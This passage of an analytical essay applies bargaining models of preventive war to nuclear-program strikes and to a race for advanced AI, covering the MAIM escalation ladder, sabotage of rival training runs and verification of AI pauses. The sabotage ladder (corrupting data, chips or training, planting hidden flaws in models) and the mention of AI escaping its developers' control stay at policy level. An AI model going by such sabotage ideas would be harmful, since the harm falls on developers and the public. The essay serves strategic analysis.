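When the rise takes two periods, neither step alone meets Powell's condition. The first raises what A can secure by 1.56 and the second by 1.36, both less than the surplus of 2. B still attacks because it anticipates the whole rise. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, proves more generally that slow shifts can cause a war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. For example, if B knows that A's power will jump several periods from now, it does best to collect concessions first and attack just before the jump.

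How slow the rise must be to avoid war therefore depends on B's patience. If B valued the next period's prize at 0.98 of the current one instead of 0.9, it would attack even if the rise took 18 periods. A government that thinks in decades may see a threat in a trend that a government facing an election next year would ignore.

### When war is too destructive to be worth it

When war is more destructive, B has less to gain by attacking. A also has less to gain by fighting later, which keeps its future demands down. For both reasons, B will tolerate a larger shift in power. The next table shows the smallest shift that leads to war when A starts with a 0.3 chance of winning, so its chance can rise by at most 0.7.

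| Fraction destroyed (d) | Threshold when δ = 0.9 | Threshold when B is extremely patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | No shift is large enough | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | No shift is large enough | No shift is large enough |

In Powell's model, no shift in power makes war worthwhile if fighting destroys at least half the prize. For an extremely patient B, Powell's condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d. If fighting destroys half the prize (d = 0.5), Δ would have to be more than 1, which is impossible because Δ is a change in a probability. The same bound holds however patient B is, because neither 1 − p nor p + Δ can exceed 1. The square bracket in B's condition therefore cannot exceed 2, and if d is at least 0.5, the left side cannot exceed 1.

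The bound, which sounds reassuring for nuclear powers, depends on several assumptions, including that a later war would be as destructive as one fought now. B is safe after the shift only because A would still lose a lot by fighting. B never attacks if the fractions of the prize that war would destroy now and later add up to at least 1. Suppose that war now would destroy 0.6 of the prize but that A, once strong, could defeat B without destroying anything. With p at 0.3 and δ at 0.9, B would then attack over any shift larger than 0.5. Whether advanced AI could let its owner win a later war with so little destruction is a separate question.

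The bound also assumes that B is the better bargainer. In Powell's version, B makes the offers, so after the shift it gives A only what A could win by fighting and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's version, A, the rising side, makes the demands and leaves B only what B could expect from a war. Future peace is then worth much less to B, and in the worked example with d at 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.31 to about 0.06. Even if fighting destroyed half the prize, B would attack over a shift of about 0.15. Powell's threshold is best read as the size of shift beyond which a declining side would fight even with every bargaining advantage.

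Total defeat has a value of zero in the model. A government that expected a worse outcome under a dominant rival might accept a more destructive war to avoid it.

Finally, the only kind of attack in the model is a war to the finish. A limited strike that delays the rival's rise can benefit the attacker even when such a war would not. With the harmless shift of 0.2, peace is worth 6.4 to B and all-out war only 5.6. Postponing the shift by one period would raise the value of peace to 6.76. B would therefore gain from a strike that achieved this delay, provided that its losses from the strike were below 0.36 and A did not retaliate.

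### Striking first and giving up ground

Preemption works the same way, although neither side's economy or army has to grow. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, so that A wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if B does. A side that keeps bargaining gives its rival the chance to strike first, so each decision to keep bargaining shifts power to the rival.

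In the original one-period example, with p at 0.6 and d at 0.2, both sides preferred any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68 to war. If f is 0.05, A needs at least 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to give up a first strike, and B needs at least 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, so A's share has to lie between 0.52 and 0.64. If f is 0.15, A needs 0.60 and B needs 0.44. Together these come to 1.04, more than the whole prize, so no division is safe from attack. In general, no safe division exists when 2f(1 − d) > d.

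Both sides would still be better off with a deal, because they cannot both strike first. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than fight a duel. Without a sheriff to enforce such a deal, neither can credibly promise to keep it. Repeated meetings help sustain cooperation in many games, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who is shot in the back cannot punish the other next time.

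Fearon doubts that an advantage in striking first often causes war by itself. Europe's leaders held extreme views about this advantage in July 1914, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons and worried about striking first only late in the crisis. Fearon thinks the advantage more often worsens other obstacles to agreement by narrowing the range of safe deals. Not every offensive weapon narrows that range. A technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, without helping whoever moves first, may make cautious states less willing to fight.

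Some prizes make whoever gains them strong enough to demand more. Examples include Czechoslovakia's border regions in 1938, the islands that Stalin wanted from Finland, and the Golan Heights in 1967.

Powell reports Fearon's later finding that war doesn't occur if each small concession changes the odds of war only slightly. The stronger side takes a little more each time, and the other side always finds the latest demand just bearable. War requires a jump in power, such as one caused by the capture of a mountain pass. How large a jump depends again on who bargains better. If the side making the concessions bargains better, the jump has to exceed d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when d is 0.2. If the side demanding them bargains better, a jump of any size can lead to war when both sides are patient enough.

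Power can also shift inside a country. Suppose that A's ruling faction takes 80 per cent of whatever the country has and expects a 50 per cent chance of keeping office after a settlement, but a 90 per cent chance after a victory. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.2, Powell's formula implies that the faction will fight unless A gets at least 0.71 of the prize, while B will concede no more than 0.68. The opposition could prevent the war by promising the rulers a larger share after they lost office, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once in power.

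### Did fear of decline cause past wars?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. The First World War is the best-known candidate. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where its Slavic allies threatened to break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but as Fearon points out, nobody could have enforced such a promise, and Austria would have had little choice but to accept a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger.

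Fearon does not conclude that this reasoning alone caused the war. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk a war they would have been glad to avoid.

*Putin's Preventive War* finds the same logic in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its earlier examples include China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, to keep American forces away from its border, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, before Egypt could absorb a large delivery of new weapons. Fear of a coming shift is a plausible motive in these very different wars, but the examples cannot show how often a shift leads to war, because they were chosen only from wars that happened.

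A statistical test has to include the shifts that passed peacefully, and it has to measure what leaders expected, which may differ from what later happened. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) estimates these expectations with a model that forecasts each state's future power. It finds that as a state's expected chance of winning a future war against a rival rose, so did the probability that the rival would start a war against it. This supports the theory's central prediction, although a forecast computed decades later may not match what leaders believed at the time.

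### Attacks on nuclear programs

Acquiring nuclear weapons is close to the sudden jump in power in the model, since it makes a state much harder to coerce or defeat. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. The targets were countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

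Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

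Fear of retaliation and international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. This fits poorly with the bargaining model, in which the more a state would lose by going to war, the larger the shift in power needed to make it attack. Part of the mismatch may come from how the study counts cases, since a government that plans an attack and then abandons it because of the likely consequences still counts as having considered one.

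High expected costs have helped dissuade the United States from attacking nuclear programs. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and that his administration discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy the main plants and even attacking them with tactical nuclear weapons. American officials decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military costs too high, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States also considered striking North Korea in 1994. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later said the government had been prepared to risk a war. High expected costs again weighed against an attack, and the two countries reached a deal that ended the crisis for some years.

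The Soviet bomb was a much larger shift, and it is the hardest case for the view that such shifts usually lead to war. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and some influential Americans kept calling for a preventive strike into the 1950s. NSC-68, a policy paper written for President Truman in 1950, rejected the idea. It argued that an atomic attack would not by itself force Moscow to surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The first two arguments are about p and d and fit the model well, but the model has no term for the third, which is a moral objection.

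Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons since 1941. Many took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and the attacks that Iran and Iraq made on each other's reactors in the 1980s. Attacks outside a war are rarer, but Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. The raid on Osiraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, far fewer than a war would have. The Iraqi and Syrian programs each depended on one main site and were not close to producing a bomb.

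These raids resemble the limited, delaying strike described above more than Powell's war to the finish. They are good evidence that states use force to stop a rival's rise, but weaker evidence about how large a shift in power it takes to start a major war.

India came close to carrying out such a plan in the 1980s, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the strike might well have led to war. Having nuclear weapons does not rule out being attacked either. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test.

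All the countries without nuclear weapons whose facilities came under attack were non-democracies, although democracies such as Britain, France, India and Australia also built or considered building the bomb. Fuhrmann suggests that courts and legislatures make a democratic government's behavior more predictable. That may make its promises easier to believe in bargaining. Democracies also tended to have fewer enemies with the motive and the means to attack them, so the pattern may partly reflect who their rivals were.

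Before the strikes on Iran began in June 2025, Fuhrmann had identified two reasons why an attack would be difficult. Iran's nuclear program was spread over many sites, and Iran could retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Despite these difficulties, Israel attacked, and nine days later the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

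Washington and Tehran were negotiating at the time. The talks may have failed because of a commitment problem, since any limits Iran accepted would have been worth little to Israel if it expected Iran to abandon them later. Uncertainty also played a role, because the attackers were acting on what Iran might do and could not be sure what it had decided. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

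### Secret programs and the war in Iraq

Powell's model treats a shift in power as something that just happens, like economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts result from a decision to build weapons. If a rival can see that decision, its threat to attack before the weapons are ready is enough to stop the program and preserve peace, however large the shift would have been.

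But if a country can build weapons in secret, its rival may attack by mistake. Suppose the rival would lose 0.4 if a weapons program were finished and 0.1 by fighting a war to prevent it. The rival would attack if it saw the program start. If it couldn't see, it would attack whenever it thought a program was more than 25 per cent likely. At a suspicion of 30 per cent, seven out of ten such attacks would hit a country that was building nothing. Suspicion would persist because, if countries never built weapons in secret, their rivals would stop worrying and a secret program would become worth the risk.

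Debs and Monteiro apply this reasoning to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons program, but on their account, attacking could still be rational if the United States was unsure whether Iraq had one and expected fairly light losses from a war.

The strongest objection to this reading came earlier, from the political scientist David Lake. His *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) tested the whole rationalist approach against the Iraq War and found it inadequate. Lake argued that Washington and Baghdad misjudged each other because each had deluded itself, and that hidden information was not an important obstacle to a deal. He added that bargaining theory leaves out the cost of governing a defeated country and the domestic interest groups that help push a government into war. Lake concluded that scholars needed a new theory of war based on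 how people actually form beliefs.

Lake's disagreement with Debs and Monteiro is smaller than this suggests. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, Lake called their work an important addition to bargaining theory that offered new insights into the Iraq War. Lake has not given up on bargaining theory either. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) write that the view of war as a bargaining failure has replaced an older one in which states simply seek victory.

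Debs and Monteiro explain why a government might attack without proof, but not why it would expect to lose little by fighting. Lake's criticism is hard to answer on this point. In the worked example, a government that expects war to destroy a tenth of the prize will attack over a shift of 0.16. If the occupation raises the true loss to three-tenths, only a shift of more than 0.51 would have justified the war. A government that overlooks the occupation can therefore start a preventive war over a shift less than a third as large as the one needed to justify it.

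## Could AI shift power fast enough to provoke a preventive attack?

States have attacked nuclear programs because a bomb would make a rival much harder to coerce. Superintelligence might shift power even further, and Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether that prospect could tempt governments into war. A later version of their study has the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the variables that they think matter most:

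- the shift in power that a government expects, including how fast and how lasting it would be
- how well an attack would work
- how much the attack would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to disable a rival's AI project whenever it looks like a bid for dominance. These forecasts are closer than they seem, because Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have sabotage in mind rather than war.

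### How large would the shift be?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its opponents while nuclear deterrence stayed in place, for example by using a cyberweapon that wrecked a state's critical infrastructure all at once. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building a defense that stopped any retaliatory strike. Jim Mitre of RAND gave the US Senate a similar warning, saying that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate in kind (Washington Times, 2025).

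Delaney estimates that a sole developer of superintelligence would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, though this is a personal judgment and does not come from a model. Delaney also describes how a small lead could grow into such an advantage. The first country to automate AI research could pull ahead quickly, then interfere with its rivals' projects while it built up its economy, its industry and eventually its armed forces.

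Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A country with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win a war but might still lose a great deal in it, perhaps including some cities. A country with an overwhelming advantage would win while losing almost nothing. In the bargaining model, a decisive advantage raises A's chance of winning to nearly 1, and an overwhelming advantage also reduces the destruction, d, to nearly 0. B could still bargain with the destruction that a war would cause if A's advantage were only decisive, but would have nothing to bargain with if it were overwhelming.

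In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will not enable any country to conquer a nuclear rival, even if it makes that country vastly richer and its conventional forces far better. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it or even make it stop building weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a state that weak would have been almost helpless without a powerful ally.

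To escape this situation, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Destroying them would mean finding and hitting submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stocks at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. For example, it would lack the information to predict a choice that an enemy general made by tossing a coin in private.

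If AI let an attacker track submarines in the oceans, the defender could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the forces that hunt them at sea. A cyberattack would probably disable the defender's nuclear command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could make even temporary disruption harder by disconnecting its nuclear systems from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

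A near-perfect defense faces similar problems. An enemy can confuse it with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by smuggling small bombs into the country. Fearon notes that governments have not managed to keep out drugs. Only something like targeted mind control would overcome all these countermeasures, and Fearon considers that fanciful.

In the bargaining model, how much a declining state loses from a shift in power depends on how destructive war would be. Suppose that state A's chance of winning a war against state B rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and that a nuclear war would destroy nine-tenths of the prize both before and after the rise. Once strong, A could get only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the prize in each period by fighting, so B could still keep 0.92. But if AI let A win the later war without destroying anything, A could demand 0.80 and leave B with 0.20.

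Fearon does allow for smaller shifts. If China were first to improve its targeting with AI, it might more easily disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. One side might also learn to break into the other's military networks while protecting its own, which could greatly strengthen its conventional forces for a while. In a serious crisis between nuclear powers, the weaker side can still raise the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends partly on which side cares more. Fearon compares this to an auction in which both sides bid with risk. AI would not remove the danger of nuclear war, and might increase it if states rushed to rebuild their nuclear forces to keep them safe.

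Rendall and colleagues reply that Fearon sets superintelligence aside too quickly. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were such a threat before modern medicine. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

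The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it does not identify a flaw in the countermeasures. Several of Fearon's limits concern missing information and the lack of any test, which greater intelligence would not remove. But without a test, neither side could be sure whether a disarming strike would work. That doubt would discourage the country with superintelligence from trying one, but its rival might want to act before finding out.

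### How fast would it come?

A declining state can tolerate a rival's gradual rise but would fight to stop the same rise if it happened all at once. The fastest change would come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI helps develop better AI, which then helps develop still better AI. Rendall and colleagues think the coding agents that AI engineers already use may be the start of one.

The tasks that people still do limit how much AI agents can speed up research. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. If agents did 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Research could therefore speed up suddenly when agents master the last of the human tasks.

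Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. Experts surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect AGI within a decade. They quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress will probably happen within a decade unless countries agree to slow down. They also list David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* among what may be the best arguments against an intelligence explosion.

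Better AI also has to become economic or military power before it shifts the odds of a war. Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that major economies and armed forces would then take more than a few years to adopt it widely. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of decisions by people who may disagree. These delays would give a rival time to respond and make a sudden shift in conventional forces unlikely. They matter less for cyberweapons, which a country can copy without building a factory.

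A rival has to fear the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities, which is currently small. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the 2025 collection, expect the leading powers to reach major advances too close together for either power to reshape the international order. They note that American export controls did not stop Chinese models such as DeepSeek from competing closely with Western ones.

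A lead of a few months could become much larger in an intelligence explosion. If the leader's research ran at ten times today's pace for six months before the follower's reached that speed, the leader would make five years of progress at today's rate in that time. The follower might avoid falling that far behind by stealing the leader's models, which Delaney thinks could remain possible well into the explosion. But China has fewer advanced chips, so it could not use stolen models as widely.

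Delaney expects the danger of an attack to be greatest if AI improves at an intermediate speed. If AI improves too slowly, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be a threat, and if it improves too quickly, the rival may not notice in time. An intelligence explosion that took between several months and a few years could produce a dangerous lead and still leave the rival time to respond.

### Sabotage as a substitute for war

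An all-out war between the United States and China would be so destructive that, in the bargaining model, no shift in power is likely to make it worthwhile. Sabotage could do far less damage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, because the rival might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate other states. They call the situation they foresee mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

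They describe an escalation ladder with five broad steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their phones and buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the data, the chips or the training process, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. The armed forces strike these sites.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

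Hendrycks and colleagues think that military strikes would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim of a secret attack might not recognize it. Their precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program.

Sabotage changes the theory because it can stop the rival's rise without a fight over the whole prize. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and war destroys a fifth of the prize. B attacks because all-out war is worth 5.6 to it and accepting the rise is worth only 4.24. If B can instead prevent the rise by sabotaging A's project in every period, and A does not retaliate, B keeps 7.6 minus ten times the cost of sabotage per period. B prefers sabotage to war if that cost is below 0.20, which is a fifth of one period's prize.

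The option of sabotage can also cause attacks that would not otherwise happen. When A's chance was going to rise only to 0.5, B preferred peace, worth 6.4, to war. But B prefers sabotage to peace whenever sabotage costs less than 0.12 per period. Low-cost sabotage therefore makes a large war less likely and small attacks more likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will be enough to deter states, since a country that expects its project to fail has no reason to begin it. Neither side would then need to attack. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to misuse its future power, but it would not need to if the threat kept it from acquiring that power. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence could postpone superintelligence without long treaty negotiations. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and want states to use the time to work out how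 to check on one another's projects.

If the threat fails, one act of sabotage may only delay A's rise. In the example with the larger rise, a one-period delay is worth about 0.58 to B. With a three-period delay, peace would be worth 5.80, slightly more than war. But B would face the same choice when the rise was close again, and by then A might have moved its computers or learned to protect them.

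### Would sabotage work?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from RAND, made the strongest early criticism of this plan. Mazarr later summarized the objections that neither country could hit the hundreds of sites that matter for AI in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

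Hendrycks and colleagues would count fewer targets because the attack they consider has a narrower aim. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, but a single insider might be able to spoil one training run. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with military tasks, even if it worked perfectly.

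The target could also protect itself by spreading training over many sites or putting its data centers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground centers would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, and that a project using them would cost several hundred billion dollars. Enemies could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in afterward. These difficulties are less serious for a country that starts building years before it needs the site.

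The lack of a clear threshold is harder to fix. A leading country could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth an attack. Delaney answers that uncertainty can deter too. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would be if none ever fired. An attacker could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate.

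Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and gives each a probability, with China as the country that feels threatened:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both of these happen, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

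Multiplying the probabilities of the three claims gives about a 25 per cent chance that the theory holds. On the first claim, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. On the second, China would care enough about its sovereignty to take large risks, but it might fear retaliation or expect to catch up without an attack. On the third, Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, though backing down might look weak. The United States would find backing down easier if China agreed to limit its AI too.

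The same figures have a more worrying implication. The first two claims together have a probability of 42 per cent, and the United States does not back down in 40 per cent of those cases, which leaves a 17 per cent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States refuses to yield. Delaney does not say how often this would lead to war. Multiplying the figures treats the claims as largely independent, although Delaney recognizes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

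Mueller explains why threats of retaliation might not prevent sabotage. A threat to start a nuclear war over a ruined training run is hard to believe. A threat to sabotage the attacker's AI in return is easier to believe, but a country that is losing the race might welcome the exchange, because its rival would have more to lose. If the attacker hopes to stay hidden, neither threat may have much effect. Even good defenses do not solve the problem when attacks take very few resources, because an attacker may then think a tiny chance of success is worth the attempt.

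However, the attacks that are easiest to hide tend to do less damage, and no country could bomb American data centers anonymously. Mueller expects great powers to remain easy to deter from major wars, because it is so clear what they would lose, and considers small attacks the harder problem. A small attack could still grow into a war if the victim misread it or felt obliged to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means and to build data centers far from cities.

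### What leaders believe

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that was just as bad for them. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, which may help explain why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely.

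Mueller argues that what leaders expect matters more than how quickly AGI is actually approaching. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a government that disagrees with him may still attack. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how much this belief could matter.

Suppose again that nuclear war would destroy nine-tenths of the prize and that A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.8. B can try to delay the rise by one period with a strike that does B no harm unless it leads to nuclear war. B does not know whether AI will let A win a later war without any destruction. The table shows the highest risk of immediate nuclear war that B would accept to carry out the strike.

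| B's estimate of the chance that AI will end nuclear deterrence | Risk B accepts if the strike is sure to cause a delay | Risk B accepts if the strike works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 26% | 15% |

B would not deliberately start an all-out nuclear war in any of these cases. But a government certain that deterrence would end would accept about thirty times as much risk as one certain that deterrence would survive. The model treats nuclear war as no worse than losing most of the prize. If nuclear war were instead as bad for B as having the whole prize forever would be good, the 26 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent.

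RAND ran crisis exercises that offer some evidence of how officials might behave. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would favor whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response from the US government, which would have meant bypassing its usual procedures. The exercises suggest that beliefs affect what people recommend, though recommending an aggressive response in an exercise is much easier than ordering one.

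Rendall and colleagues doubt that most governments believe in superintelligence strongly enough to go to war over it. They also question whether an attack could eliminate a rival's program. But they think a state might risk nuclear war if it saw clear evidence that the rival's leading AI was already in an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence would then seem real, and the state might not have time to wait for more evidence. Governments' skepticism could therefore help prevent an attack for years but disappear within months.

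A crisis that began over something else could be even more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks leaders are unlikely to plan such a strike in peacetime, but that in a severe crisis each side may fear the other is about to strike. Secret sabotage could add to the danger, because one side might enter a confrontation unaware that its systems were already compromised.

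This makes it hard to decide what to tell governments. Clark asks whether to tell policymakers how powerful AI may become or to say little and hope for the best. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure, but notes that companies and individuals have strong reasons to talk it up to investors. Katzke and Futerman point out that the argument for racing, that superintelligence would be decisive, might also give a rival a reason to fight. But MAIM works only if states take superintelligence seriously and know that their rivals are ready to attack.

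### Attacks by the leader

Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive attack more likely from a country that already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly than from a country that is behind, although most of the debate is about the second case. In the bargaining model, the country with AGI is the declining side, since it will lose its advantage when others catch up. It would also have seen what the technology can do, whereas a country trying to stop the first AGI would have to rely on forecasts. If AGI improved the leader's weapons, the leader might also suffer smaller losses by attacking.

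The American nuclear monopoly gives some reason to doubt that AI would provoke a preventive attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, although it expected to lose its lead. But a country with AGI could sabotage computers without occupying anyone's territory, so it would have an easier option than American leaders had then.

### Should data centers be easy or hard to attack?

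To discourage attacks, Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and hardening data centers, with enough spare capacity that progress does not depend on a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a strategy around the same idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defenses against fast-changing AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whether or not it gets to AGI first. They model the strategy on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

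Hendrycks and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same period. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses because each wanted the other to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to reach a similar understanding not to fortify their largest data centers. Mueller observes that protection discourages attacks and vulnerability can reassure a rival, but a country cannot fully have both.

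Which policy is safer depends largely on whether Fearon is right. If nuclear deterrence will survive, a rival that cannot sabotage the leader can still tolerate the leader's success, so protecting data centers removes a cause of conflict. If deterrence might fail, the same protection would force the rival to choose between submission and war. It might attack before the defenses were finished, unless the leader could credibly promise not to abuse its power.

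## Could rivals check that an agreement to slow down was being kept?

A country could bargain with a rival over the rival's rise, instead of sabotaging its AI or putting up with the rise. Most models of preventive war rule this out, because they let the two sides divide only a prize such as territory. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) also lets them divide resources, such as weapons, that determine each side's chance of winning a war in the next period. The rising side can then always give up enough of its future strength to satisfy the other, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

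In the earlier example, where war destroys a fifth of the prize, B would get 5.6 from attacking but only 4.24 from letting A's chance of winning rise from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose A instead agrees to stop at 0.6 and lets B have the whole prize in the first period. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.52 × 10 = 5.68 to B and 4.32 to A, who would get 2.4 from a war.

States have made bargains like this. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Its monitoring would give early warning if either country began to rearm, although the Authority could not physically force them to comply.

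An agreement to slow AI development would also limit a source of power, but it would be easier to reverse, because a country that pauses keeps its chips and researchers and could resume work in secret, while a navy that has scrapped its battleships needs years to replace them. AI also produces wealth, and Chadefaux finds that war can return when the same thing brings both benefits and power, if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does. Knowledge is also hard to hand over, but Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge yields little power without material resources. For AI, the main such resource is chips.

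### How soon would a rival have to notice?

Suppose that A secretly breaks a pause and its chance of winning a war rises by 0.03 a month. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a very patient B would fight to prevent that chance from rising by more than 0.25. A would reach that threshold in 0.25 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 8.3 months, so B can accept the pause only if it expects to discover cheating within about eight months. If B would then need two months to restart its own program or force A to stop, it has about six months to discover the cheating.

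Better algorithms shorten this time because the same hidden chips achieve more each month. In the table, A's monthly gain starts at 0.03 and then grows. The last column shows the monthly chance of discovering the project that B needs to have a 90 per cent chance of catching it in time.

| Growth in A's monthly gain | Months until the shift reaches 0.25 | Monthly chance of discovery B needs |
|---|---|---|
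| None | 8.3 | 24% |
| 10% a month | 6.4 | 30% |
| 25% a month | 5.0 | 37% |
| 50% a month | 4.1 | 43% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure a monthly shift in the odds of a war. But they show why a method of checking that worked well for missiles, which take years to build, might be too slow for AI.

### Why states refuse inspections

A country can usually prove that it is not arming by letting its rival send inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this, even though it would save them a lot of money, because inspectors who see enough to reassure the rival may also learn how to attack the country they inspect.

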